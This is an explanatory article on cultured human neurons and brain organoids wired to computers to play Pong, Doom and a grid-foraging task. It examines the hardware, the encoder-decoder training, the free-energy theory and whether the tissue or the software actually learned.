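# Brain organoids and cultured neurons that play video games: what they can do and what they imply for computing on living tissue

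## What are brain organoids and neuron cultures, and how does a computer exchange signals with them?

A neuron culture is a flat layer of living neurons in a dish, usually with supporting cells among them. A brain organoid is a small ball of neural tissue, grown from stem cells, that forms some of the structures of a developing brain. Both are electrically active, and when either rests on a chip with electrodes, a computer can record its activity and send electrical pulses back. Neuroscientists have used this setup to give neurons simple tasks since the early 2000s, when Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom first got a dish of cortical neurons to learn from feedback, according to *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). For most of the next two decades, such cultures steered real or simulated robots, and video games followed in 2022.

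The best-known experiments used different kinds of tissue. Flat cultures played Pong in 2022, with roughly 800,000 cells, and the shooter game Doom in 2026, with roughly 200,000. Organoids grown from mouse cells learned to balance a pole. Press coverage tends to confuse the two kinds of tissue. Hindustan Times' *Spark notes*, for example, classifies Pong and Doom as "organoid intelligence", although neither experiment used organoids.

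### From a blood cell to a neuron

The human cells start as a blood or skin sample from an adult donor. A lab reprograms them, typically by switching on a few genes that are normally active in the early embryo. They become induced pluripotent stem cells, which can keep dividing and can turn into almost any cell type in the body. To make neurons, the lab adds chemicals that block the signals that would otherwise lead the stem cells to become other cell types.

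In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they prepared cultures of neurons that steered through a small grid in search of food. Most of the researchers work at Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind the Pong and Doom cultures. They made two kinds of neuron, one typical of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and one typical of the hippocampus (a region involved in memory), and froze them after 30 and 40 days. On the day of use, they thawed a batch and kept it only if more than 90% of the cells were alive. For the mixed cultures, they put 100,000 neurons of each kind on a coated chip in a tiny drop of fluid, sometimes on top of astrocytes, which are supporting cells. A week later, they gave the cultures a drug for one day to stop any remaining dividing cells from multiplying. They then fed the cultures and kept them at body temperature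 for about two months before the first experiment.

An organoid can start from the same stem cells as a flat culture, but the cells grow into a three-dimensional ball and do much of the arranging themselves. A group in Vienna published the technique for cerebral organoids in 2013. An organoid holds from tens of thousands to a few million cells, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Organoids have more of a brain's internal organisation than a flat layer does, which makes them useful for studying development and disease. Their thickness makes them harder to connect to a computer, because a chip under an organoid touches only the cells at the bottom, whereas a flat culture lies directly on the electrodes.

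### Spikes and electrodes

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the cell to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it releases chemicals that change the next cell's voltage. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so the information lies mainly in which neurons fire and when.

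Synapses also change with use, and any claim of learning depends on this plasticity. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the software of Cortical Labs' device, points to one form called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which depends on the order of spikes on the two sides of a synapse to within milliseconds. In the textbook version, the connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. Experimenters can't set the strength of a synapse in a dish to any value they like, as a programmer can with a connection in an artificial network. They can only choose which pulses to deliver, where and when, and hope that the synapses change in a useful way.

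The multi-electrode array delivers those pulses and records the response. The array in the Pong work recorded 1,024 channels at once. The CL1, the commercial device on which the Doom cultures ran, is far coarser. *Neural interface*, the documentation for the code that ran Doom, lists 64 channels, of which the hardware reserves five (numbers 0, 4, 7, 56 and 63), leaving 59 for use. If the channel numbers run row by row over an eight-by-eight grid, four of the reserved channels are the empty corners, and the fifth is probably a reference electrode. The reserved channels explain why Jacobs, in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, counts 59 electrodes, while the recordings that Hogan and colleagues print list 64 channels. Zhou and colleagues used sixty-electrode chips.

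Each CL1 channel takes 25,000 voltage samples a second, fast enough to trace the shape of a spike. When the device detects a spike, it can give the program 75 samples, covering one millisecond before the detection and two after. The device misses most of the tissue, because it has only 59 electrodes for about 200,000 cells, or some 3,400 cells per electrode, and each electrode picks up only the cells near it. Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that such recordings vary with the distance to the cell, its maturity and the material in between, and they aim for consistency from one trial to the next instead of an exact voltage.

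To send signals to the neurons, the computer stimulates them with pulses of electric current. A typical pulse is 2 microamperes (millionths of an ampere), negative for 200 microseconds and then positive for 200, so that no net charge builds up. Cortical Labs caps the current at 3 microamperes and the rate within a burst at 200 pulses a second. A pulse can start 80 to 120 microseconds after the program sends the command. Older set-ups controlled entirely from the programming language Python took more than 60 milliseconds to respond, which is very slow compared with the timing differences that affect synapses.

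### Once round the loop

In a closed loop, the neurons' activity changes the stimulation they receive next. The grid task of Zhou and colleagues is simple enough to trace through a full loop.

The game state comes first. The player stands on a six-by-six grid with food somewhere on it, and a simulated smell gives one of three readings: −1 if the food is to the left, 0 if it is straight ahead, +1 if it is to the right or behind. The encoder, a piece of software, turns that reading x into a pulse rate by interpolating between a lowest and a highest frequency:

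F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) · (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

With limits of 4 and 40 pulses a second, "left" becomes 4, "ahead" 22 and "right or behind" 40. In the later runs, a patch of electrodes in the middle of the chip delivered the pulses, all at the same rate. The neurons respond with spikes, and the decoder, also software, counts them in three regions around the patch, one each for "forward", "turn left" and "turn right". It corrects each count for how active that region was before the game, and the region with the highest corrected count determines the move.

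After each move, the electrodes deliver feedback stimulation. If the move earned a reward, they deliver five orderly bursts at 100 pulses a second. Otherwise, they deliver irregular pulses at random places and times, which are supposed to disrupt existing connections so that others can form. The encoder then receives the new game state, and the loop starts again. With the settings that worked best, one move took two to four seconds and the feedback lasted twice as long as the move. So although the electronics can react within a fraction of a millisecond, feedback may arrive seconds after the spikes that caused the move. It is not obvious that spike-timing-dependent plasticity alone can link events that far apart.

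Zhou and colleagues write the whole chain as

y = d(b(e(x)))

where x is the game state, e the encoder, b the biological response, d the decoder and y the action. The middle term is the odd one. In their scheme e and d are fixed functions for the length of a trial, while b drifts: it depends on everything the tissue has been through, including the feedback, and it also changes spontaneously when nobody is stimulating it.

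The terms for judging such a system come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The learner takes actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. In the grid task, reaching food adds 2, hitting a wall subtracts 0.2, and any other move adds the change in the strength of the smell. An episode is one run of the game from start to reset, here 30 moves in some trials and 150 in others. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. Standard algorithms such as DQN and PPO use the rewards to calculate how to adjust the numbers inside an artificial network. A neuron culture can't take in the reward as a number, so the experimenter has to translate it into pulses and establish in each experiment whether those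 pulses work as a reward at all.

### Three places where learning can sit

If the score goes up, the encoder, the decoder or the neurons have changed. The encoder may have learned to send pulses that force the right response from unchanged tissue. The decoder may have learned to read a fixed response better, or to ignore the spikes and pick whichever action usually raises the score. Or the tissue itself may have adapted, as headlines about neurons learning a game imply.

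Each possibility has its own control. Researchers can freeze the encoder and decoder during the trial, so that only the tissue can improve. They can shuffle which spikes count towards which action, and if the score hardly changes, the decoder was ignoring the tissue. They can run the game on a dish with fluid but no cells to see how much the electronics achieve alone. Cortical Labs also supplies a simulator that replaces the live culture with random spikes or an old recording, neither of which responds to stimulation.

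The empty-dish and scrambled-decoding controls test whether the tissue affects the score, but not whether it learned. A culture that never changes can still be necessary if it turns the input into spike patterns that a trained decoder can use. Of the three controls, only freezing the software rules out the possibility that the decoder learned instead of the tissue.

Zhou and colleagues ran all three. They measured how often the decoded move matched the correct one, which would happen one time in three by blind guessing. In the best 1% of their configurations, with the software frozen, the figure rose from 0.39 in the first episode to 0.53 in the fifth. With scrambled decoding it fell from 0.32 to 0.29, and in dishes without cells it stayed below 0.10. One of the shuffles swapped left and right but didn't change "forward", and about two thirds of the improvement remained, so the cultures had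 mostly learned when to go forward.

These controls are better than most, but they have weaknesses. The empty dish did much worse than guessing, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The team did the scrambling afterwards, on recordings it had selected because they scored well under the true decoding. Recordings selected this way would score worse after scrambling even if nothing had been learned. In the best 10% of configurations, the rise is smaller, from 0.35 to 0.42. The encoder was also frozen only within a trial. Between trials, the team searched through 1,296 encoder settings over about 4,000 hours of play, which is also a kind of learning, done in software.

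### What a customer can buy or rent

Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1* advertises the device as a box that needs no external computer, with a chip with living neurons, a life-support system, a touchscreen, on-board recording and USB ports for cameras or motors. The buyer writes ordinary Python code to stimulate the cells and react to their spikes. Upkeep is not always automated, and in three of the four groups of cultures in the grid study, staff changed the fluid by hand every day.

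People without a lab can rent access to CL1s through Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud*, which lets them run code on the company's own machines from a web browser. Sean Cole, an outside developer, worked on Doom this way. The machines are in Melbourne and Singapore. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* reported 120 in Melbourne in March 2026. A rack of 20 started up in Singapore that August, according to Stan's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026), and the company has talked about having around 1,000 units there.

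Cortical Labs says about 40 labs, companies and individuals either own a CL1 or pay for remote access, and another 4,000 people are on a waiting list, according to a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*. IT Brief Australia describes the cloud service as open to the public, which presumably means that anyone may sign up but most then have to wait.

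FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out organoids instead of selling a device. Each unit of its Neuroplatform holds four organoids. Each organoid is half a millimetre wide and has about 10,000 neurons and eight electrodes. The platform can send the tissue electrical pulses and also give it dopamine, a chemical that brains use in signalling reward. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain organoid bioprocessors now available to rent for $500 per month* lists what an academic subscriber gets: shared use of four organoids around the clock, live stimulation and recording through Python, data storage and technical support. Access is free for selected projects. Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* reports that in the platform's first year, teams at 34 universities asked for access and nine institutions received it.

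## How did neurons in a dish play Pong, and did they learn?

In 2001, Shahaf and Marom got a culture of rat cortical neurons to learn without any reward. They sent slow, regular pulses into the network until a chosen electrode picked up the response they wanted, then paused the pulses before starting again. Over many rounds, the networks tended to produce that response sooner. A few years later, Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida connected a dish of rat neurons to a flight simulator. Software turned the plane's tilt into stimulation and the neurons' responses into movements of the controls, and the loop could hold the plane roughly level.

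Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, trace such closed-loop experiments from Steve Potter's group, which used a culture to steer a simulated animal, to the Pong work. Researchers dispute how much of the early work amounted to learning. Potter's group reported goal-directed learning in rat neurons in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*. *The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI* (2023), a paper with Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs as lead contact, dismisses some preliminary goal-directed studies as too fragile or too thinly described to show learning. Kagan has a stake in this dispute because Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, presented the Pong experiment as the first to establish goal-directed adaptation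 in a dish.

### One rally, signal by signal

The system, DishBrain, runs a simplified Pong with a single paddle. The ball bounces around the court until it gets past the paddle, which ends the rally.

Each of eight stimulating electrodes represents a different height of the ball relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate represents the ball's distance from the paddle's wall. When the ball is a little above the paddle, for example, the electrode for that height delivers 75-millivolt pulses. The rate rises linearly from four pulses a second when the ball is at the far wall to 40 when it reaches the paddle's wall.

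Every 10 milliseconds, the software counts the neurons' spikes in the motor regions, parts of the chip that the team assigned in advance to "up" and "down", and moves the paddle in the direction with more spikes. This changes the ball's height relative to the paddle, so the stimulation may switch to a different electrode. The delay from spike to stimulation is about 5 milliseconds.

If the paddle meets the ball, all eight electrodes fire together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and play continues. If it misses, the electrodes deliver 150-millivolt pulses at 5 a second for four seconds, at random places and times. After a four-second pause, a new ball starts in a random direction. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi et al., 2025) reports an average of 69 rallies per 20-minute session. At eight seconds per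 miss, a culture therefore spent around nine of its 20 minutes receiving random stimulation or no stimulation.

The decoder has no trained weights, so training in the decoder can't explain a rising score. The score could still rise without learning in the tissue if the "up" region lay beside the electrodes that signal a high ball, because stimulation could spread sideways and push the paddle the right way. To rule this out, the team split the motor area into four regions, two for each direction, and counterbalanced them.

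A pulse from a stimulating electrode also shows up on the recording electrodes, where software can wrongly count it as a spike. This happened in a pilot study in which an algorithm chose among motor layouts according to how well they scored. The algorithm came to choose some layouts more often than others even on chips where no layout should have scored better than another. Kagan and colleagues concluded that their filter was letting the pulses through, and replaced it with a cruder one that ignores all motor activity whenever the system sends a stimulation command.

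The researchers kept one adjustment in the decoder. Few cultures fire equally on both sides, and uneven activity drives the paddle into a corner, so the software rescales each region's activity towards a common target of 20 spikes a second. This scaling might raise the score by itself if it were still settling during play, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because live cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any stimulation did not improve significantly.

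### Why random pulses should teach a culture anything

Neither kind of feedback is an obvious reward. Nobody gave the cells food or dopamine, and there is no reason to think that neurons in a dish prefer 100 pulses a second to five. The design came from the free-energy principle, a theory developed by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London and the paper's last author.

The principle concerns any system that keeps itself separate from its surroundings, from a cell to an animal. According to the theory, such a system behaves as if it had a model of what causes its sensory input, and it acts and adapts so that the input stays unsurprising. The surprise of an input s is defined as −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the model assigns to s. An input with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6.

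A system can't usually calculate its surprise directly, since that would mean summing over every possible cause of the input. It can work with an upper bound, the variational free energy:

F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the system's current guess about the causes of its input is from the best guess it could make given that input. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. The system can lower F either by improving its guess, which shrinks D, or by acting on the world so that more probable input arrives. Friston calls this combined account of perception and action active inference.

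In Pong, every hit brings the same short burst, which a model can learn to predict. A miss brings pulses at random places and times, which no amount of learning can make predictable, so the remaining way to lower F is to miss less often. The theory therefore predicts that the paddle should meet the ball more often over time, even though the culture gets no instruction to hit it.

That is a bold prediction for a flat layer of cells. It is also incomplete, because the principle specifies a quantity that should fall but not which synapses must change, or how, to lower it.

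### The scores

Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of each with the remaining 15. Human cells played 138 of them and mouse cells 101. The other 160 were controls: chips that held only the nutrient fluid, live cultures that received no stimulation, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. The researchers scored play by the number of hits per miss, which they called average rally length.

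| Group | Sessions | Separate cultures | Hits per miss, first 5 min | Hits per miss, last 15 min | Balls returned, last 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells | 138 | 11 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Mouse cells | 101 | 9 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 50% |
| Fluid only | 80 | 6 (chips) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 47% |
| Live cells, no stimulation | 42 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Simulated noise | 38 | 3 (random seeds) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 44% |

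The last column is a conversion: a player with r hits per miss returns roughly r/(r + 1) of the balls.

The neurons played Pong poorly. After five minutes of practice, human neurons returned about 53% of balls, compared with 47% for a chip that held fluid but no cells. About 48% of the human cultures' late rallies ended without a hit, compared with 53% for the cell-free chip. Rallies of more than three hits made up 11% of the human cultures' late rallies, not significantly more than the cell-free chip's 9%. DeepMind's algorithms mastered the game years ago, though with far more practice.

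Average scores still improved, but only in the two groups that had both living neurons and information about the ball. In the last 15 minutes, the human cultures outscored the fluid by 0.83 standard deviations and the mouse cultures outscored it by 0.55. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human-cell session would outscore a randomly chosen fluid session about 72% of the time. More paddle movement doesn't explain the gain, because the simulated noise moved the paddle about one and a half times as far as the neurons did and scored no better for it.

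The human cells started at 0.67 hits per miss, significantly worse than the fluid and the noise. Kagan and colleagues report that they were also significantly worse than the mouse cells, but in the supplementary table that difference narrowly misses significance (p = 0.08). They suggest that the human cells' paddle control was at first maladaptive, or perhaps exploratory. It may also be that uneven spontaneous firing moves a paddle less usefully than electronic noise does. Consistent with this, the unstimulated live cultures also started below the fluid, though not significantly. About half of the human cells' improvement only brought them up to where the empty chips had started.

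The paper's p-values are tiny, around 10⁻¹⁹ for the human cells' improvement, but they should be discounted because the tests treat each session as an independent sample. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions from the same dish resemble one another. The team also didn't randomise the experiments or hide from the experimenters which condition was running, although they masked the conditions where possible before the final analysis. These problems don't make the effect disappear, but the strength of the evidence depends on some 20 dishes, not hundreds of sessions.

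The same caution applies to the finding, popular with the press, that human neurons play better than mouse neurons. Late in play, the gap was 0.36 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The mouse cells came from embryonic brains and the human cells from reprogrammed stem cells, and they matured over different periods, so species is only one of the differences. Kagan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

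Some cultures evidently did not learn at all. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior*, a later analysis of DishBrain recordings from 24 cultures, examines what separates successful from unsuccessful learning. The original paper reports that cultures never outperformed the controls when their spontaneous activity was too lopsided between the motor regions.

Kagan and colleagues tested the cultures over several days and found no robust improvement from one session to the next. The cultures seemed to relearn the game each time. They say this is expected because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. But the result also fits a more modest explanation, in which minutes of stimulation shift the network into a state that happens to suit the game, and that state fades once the stimulation stops.

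### Taking the feedback away

The team then tested whether feedback drives the improvement by changing only the feedback and keeping the rest of the game the same. This was the most informative experiment, with 486 more sessions, three a day for three days, under three sets of rules.

Under the standard rules, 27 cultures received the orderly burst after a hit and the random pulses after a miss. Another 17 played with silent feedback. They received no burst after a hit, and a miss was followed by an equally long period without stimulation before a new ball started in a random direction. The remaining 15 had no feedback. The electrodes still signaled the ball's position, but after a miss the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and kept moving.

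To allow for differences between dishes, the team compared each culture's score with its own unstimulated activity. In the last 15 minutes, cultures with standard feedback scored 43% above that baseline, those with silent feedback 21% and those with no feedback 8%. Only the standard group improved significantly over the session. Its lead over the group without feedback was 0.85 standard deviations, about the same as the gap between human cells and fluid in the main experiment.

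This is better evidence of learning than the comparison with empty chips. All the dishes contained living neurons and received the signal for the ball's position, so responding to that signal can't alone explain the gap. The gap must be due at least partly to the consequences of hitting and missing.

The silent group's result is harder to interpret. Kagan and colleagues take it as a sign that cultures can learn even from an interruption, because 21% is significantly more than 8%. In the supplement, however, they also report that under standard feedback, chips covered with human kidney cells, which don't fire spikes, scored 19% above their own unstimulated baseline, and chips with only fluid scored 14% above theirs. Kidney cells can't learn Pong, so a rise of that size presumably reflects the stimulation itself, perhaps because pulses still leak into the recording. The silent cultures did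 about as well as the kidney cells, and their share of rallies that ended without a hit was indistinguishable from that of the cultures with no feedback.

The experiment lacked a control for the effects of stimulation itself. The three groups differed in the amount and kind of stimulation they received, as well as in whether it depended on their play. Kagan and colleagues concede that this makes their conclusions tentative, and they suggest testing stimulation decoupled from the game. The usual way to do that is to record all the feedback one culture receives and replay it to a second culture, whose own hits and misses then don't affect the feedback it gets. If the second culture improved just as much, the bursts and random pulses would be changing the tissue in some general way, rather than teaching it through the consequences of its play.

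### Free energy or ordinary plasticity?

Even if the cultures did learn from the consequences of their activity, that wouldn't show they were minimising surprise. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN institute in Japan, told Scientific American that it remained open whether predictability itself or some other feature of the stimulation had shaped the cells' behaviour. Isomura does not oppose the theory, and has co-written a paper with Friston on free energy in cultured neurons.

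Other differences between the two kinds of feedback could also explain the scores. The feedback for a miss was less predictable than the feedback for a hit, but it also had twice the voltage, lasted forty times as long, came at a twentieth of the rate and ended in a pause. The team chose the higher voltage because they expected it to force cells to fire whatever state they were in, which would disrupt the culture more. The scores would have been the same whether a culture shifted away from strong, disruptive stimulation or from unpredictable stimulation.

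Kagan and colleagues themselves describe how ordinary plasticity could improve play. High firing rates strengthen synapses, so a burst at 100 pulses a second just after a hit may stabilise the connections that were active when the paddle met the ball. Random pulses after a miss may weaken or disrupt the connections just used. Over 69 repetitions in a session, activity patterns that lead to hits should persist more often than those that lead to misses. This explanation requires only that synapses respond to the timing and rate of spikes, without any model of the game or expectations.

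The researchers don't regard plain plasticity as a rival to the free-energy explanation. They suggest that strengthening by bursts and scrambling by noise may be how the tissue reduces its free energy. This position is coherent, but it weakens the experiment as a test of the free-energy principle. If those changes would produce the result anyway, the result can't favour the principle over plain plasticity. An experiment could distinguish the two by holding voltage, rate and duration equal and varying only the predictability, for instance by following every miss with four seconds of strong pulses in exactly the same pattern. On the free-energy account, that pattern should lose its effect as the culture comes to expect it, whereas it should keep working if what matters is disruption by strong pulses.

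The team did look for surprise inside the cells. They divided the chip into 18 clusters of 50 electrodes and calculated the entropy of the spiking in windows of 100 milliseconds:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a spike in a window. The theory led them to expect that entropy would fall during play and jump after random feedback, and it did both. But as long as p is below one half, this measure goes up whenever the cells fire more. At p = 0.1 it is 0.47 bits and at p = 0.2 it is 0.72. Pulses strong enough to force cells to fire will raise it whether or not anything is surprised. Dividing by the number of spikes, as the team also did, deals with part of this problem, and the jump remained.

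In the corrected figures, entropy after a miss was higher in the cultures with silent feedback than in those with random feedback, yet the silent group learned less, if it learned at all. This is awkward if entropy stands for surprise, because more surprise went with less learning. Kagan and colleagues reply that the relevant unpredictability is that of the outside world. They grant, in effect, that silence is easy to predict, but argue that a miss is still more uncertain than a hit because the new ball's direction is random. They call the findings supportive of the principle but not conclusive. That seems about right, although "compatible" would be safer than "supportive", since the theory could accommodate either result.

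Other recordings show that the network did change. Activity in the two sets of motor regions became less correlated over the first five minutes and then levelled off, as expected if "up" and "down" were separating into distinct commands. The trend is highly statistically significant but accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The overall firing rate stayed flat, so the cultures weren't simply becoming more active.

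### The dispute over "sentience" and "intelligence"

The paper's full title says that neurons in a dish "learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world". In the introduction, Kagan and colleagues propose that the cultures meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They took the definition from a 2020 paper by Friston, Wanja Wiese and Allan Hobson. Most readers take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, and the paper has no evidence about feeling.

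Five months after publication, the same journal, *Neuron*, printed an objection signed by 30 people. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) disputed the claim that a single layer of cortical neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". It said that the article had drawn enthusiastic media coverage and a widespread negative reaction from scientists, and it defended that reaction as legitimate. Judging by the team's reply, it also accused them of overselling the work, leaving out earlier research and encouraging an ethical debate based on misunderstandings. Ilya Monosov of Washington University in St. Louis and Emmanuel Procyk of the University of Lyon wrote the letter, and the other 28 signed it and commented on drafts.

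In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had meant "sentient" in a modest technical sense, not to excite readers. They noted that the free-energy literature routinely gives everyday words narrow meanings: "surprise" is an improbability, "beliefs" are probability distributions, and "sentient behaviour" is another name for active inference. They had added their explicit definition in response to comments on a draft that had been public since 2021. They also cited a collection of 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fit their usage. They admitted that their introduction had omitted some earlier work for lack of space, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

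The reply is right that the paper defines sentience, but the definition is too broad. It covers noise-cancelling headphones, which respond to incoming sound through an adaptive internal process, and hardly anyone would call them sentient. Shahaf and Marom's cultures would also have qualified in 2001. The claim is therefore true under the technical definition but neither new nor surprising, and nothing in the experiment supports it in the ordinary sense of the word. People who see only the headline won't see the definition in the introduction, and most of them associate sentience with pain and pleasure, so the word was an odd choice if the aim was deflationary.

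The word "intelligence" is easier to defend. Kagan told Scientific American that he means the ability to collate information and apply it in adaptive behaviour in a given environment, and that the cultures show no signs of consciousness. If their improvement was learning, they meet that standard at a very low level. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022), a British press office for science, that the work was "super cool" but unsurprising, since networks of neurons adapt to input. She said these were simple circuit responses, not science-fiction intelligence.

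In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, avoids the word "sentience" because some people use it for experiences that feel good or bad, while others mean only responsiveness. For the second usage, he cites both the Pong paper and the team's reply.

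## Who learned to play Doom, the neurons or the software?

In late February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of about 200,000 cultured human neurons on a CL1 playing the 1993 shooter Doom. The independent researcher Sean Cole had coded the first working version with the company's programming interface. The character wandered, fired at enemies and died often. The company's staff compare the cells to a beginner who has never seen a computer, but they have no doubt that the cells are learning. PC Gamer's *A petri dish of human neurons has learned to play Doom* quotes Brett Kagan answering yes to whether the cells are learning.

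Kagan was more careful in an interview that May, *Meet the neuroscientist teaching neurons in a dish to play video games* (2026). He said the project "wasn't a rigorous scientific experiment". It came out of a hackathon that the company organised to see what newcomers to the field could build with its tools.

The company released the video, and Cole released his code with notes on how to run it. No paper with data from the living cells seems to have followed. The grid study by Zhou and colleagues, from May 2026, concerns a far simpler task. So there are no published scores or learning curves for the live culture, and no count of how many cultures played. Most of what outsiders can establish about the demonstration comes from the code.

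### From the screen to the neurons and back

The game runs on an ordinary computer, in a version of Doom made for AI research. Ten times a second, Cole's program collects the player's health, ammunition, position and speed, along with the positions of up to five enemies. It also measures the distance to the walls along 12 lines of sight, according to *Curriculum learning*, a page of the project's documentation. The program can also use a shrunken image of the screen.

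The encoder is an artificial neural network that turns all this into 16 numbers: a pulse rate (4 to 40 a second) and a current (1 to 2.5 microamperes) for each of eight electrodes. *Neural interface* describes a single pulse per cycle, in which case only the current would vary, although settings elsewhere in the code allow many more pulses.

The CL1 delivers the pulses and counts the spikes in eight groups of electrodes. One group consists of the stimulating electrodes themselves. The other seven have three or four electrodes each and bear the names of actions: forward, backward, left, right, turn left, turn right and attack. The decoder then gives each possible action a a score:

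z_a = w_a1 · n_1 + w_a2 · n_2 + … + w_a8 · n_8

where n_1 to n_8 are the spike counts and the w's are weights that the software learns. The higher an action's score, the more likely the program is to choose it. In the version that DOOM Neuron's *PPO training* documents, there are 54 actions, one for each combination of moving, sidestepping, turning and shooting, so the decoder has 432 weights.

The weights connect every group to every action, so a group's name is a poor guide to what its spikes do. Spikes in the "attack" group may make the player turn. In Pong, activity in the "up" region moved the paddle up, and there were no weights to train.

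The encoder's signals also have no fixed meanings. In the published code, the same eight electrodes carry all the signals, and the encoder learns how to use them. This differs from the description in the video by David Hogan, the company's chief technology officer, who says that a demon on the left of the screen triggers electrodes on the left of the chip, which would be a map like the one in Pong.

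*The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a comment Cole wrote in the code: "The CL1 device performs NO computation." He means that the program on the device only sends pulses to the neurons and returns spike counts, while the game, the encoder, the decoder and their training run elsewhere. The neurons also receive feedback stimulation, much as in Pong, so the encoder, the decoder and the tissue can all change during training.

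### Training an encoder through living cells

Programmers normally train a network by backpropagation, which multiplies the slopes of all the steps between a weight and the final result to calculate how a small change in that weight would alter the result. For Cole's encoder, one of those steps is the culture, which has no slope to put into the calculation. Nobody has a formula for how its spike counts depend on the current, the counts jump in whole numbers, and the same pulse produces different counts on different occasions.

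PPO gets around this by treating the stimulation as a move in a game. The encoder doesn't settle on one current for an electrode. It produces a probability distribution over the allowed range, and the program draws a current from it at random. Write p(u|s) for the probability of drawing stimulation u in game state s, and R(u) for the average reward that follows, whatever the neurons and the demons do in between. The expected reward is

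J = Σ p(u|s) · R(u)

The encoder's weights affect only p, so the slope of J with respect to those weights is

∇J = Σ ∇p(u|s) · R(u) = Σ p(u|s) · ∇log p(u|s) · R(u)

(With a continuous range of currents, the sums become integrals.) The last expression is an average over stimulations drawn from p, so the program can estimate it by playing. It needs the slope of the log-probability, which it can calculate exactly because the encoder is ordinary software. The program doesn't need the neurons' slope, because it uses the reward only as a number that it observes afterwards.

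Suppose a demon appears on the left, the encoder randomly picks a current of 2.3 microamperes for one electrode, and the next few seconds of play go better than usual. The software then makes currents near 2.3 microamperes more likely in similar scenes, without determining why they helped.

PPO adds two refinements. A third network predicts the reward to be expected in each situation, and the program uses the difference A between the actual outcome and that prediction in place of the raw reward. It also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. If ρ is the new probability of a choice divided by the old one, the program maximises the average of

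min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

so it gains nothing by making a successful choice more than 20% likelier in a single update. The same procedure trains the decoder, whose choices have log-probabilities too. An update comes after every 2,048 steps, or about three and a half minutes of play at ten steps a second. A live culture can't be sped up, so this is slow by the standards of game-playing software.

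The method works with any black box that passes on enough of the signal. That makes it useful for living tissue, but it also makes a rising score weak evidence that the tissue learned anything.

### The objection, and Cole's replies

The encoder has the positions of the enemies, so it could learn to stimulate the neurons into producing the right spikes without the neurons themselves changing. The neurons would then only carry a noisy signal between two pieces of trained software. The decoder could also ignore the spikes.

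Cole tried to keep the decoder from playing the game itself. When he used a decoder with an additional layer, it learned to play even though its input was random spikes from a simulator. In his comments on the settings, reproduced on another documentation page, *Encoder decoder*, he warns that such a decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it becomes the player. A bias, a constant added to an action's score regardless of the spikes, also led the decoder to make its own predictions about where to move. For the video he therefore used a linear decoder with all biases set to zero.

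A decoder fed with noise gets no information about the game, but it can still play by learning a fixed habit. On the four easier levels of the corridor map that Cole used for training, training tends to produce a habit of running straight towards the armour at the far end. This habit fails only on the fifth level.

Cole also added ablations that replace the spike counts with zeros or with random numbers between 0 and 1. According to his notes, learning occurred with real spikes from the CL1 but not with either replacement. He concludes that the cells do the learning.

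The zero condition can't support that conclusion. With no biases and no spikes, every score is zero whatever the weights are, so the program always picks among all actions with equal probability. It couldn't learn in this condition even if the neurons normally contributed only a constant level of activity.

The random condition is a better test but still not a fair one, because its numbers are usually smaller than real spike counts. Spike counts are never negative, so a group that fires steadily acts like a bias term in the decoder. If the group averages ten spikes per cycle, a weight of 0.3 adds 3 to an action's score and makes that action about 20 times more likely relative to the others. Real cultures typically produce 5 to 50 spikes per cycle in total, whereas eight random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to about 4. A decoder may therefore learn a fixed preference for certain actions faster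 from real spikes than from random numbers, even if the spikes carry no information about the game. Shuffling the culture's own counts in time would have been a fairer comparison.

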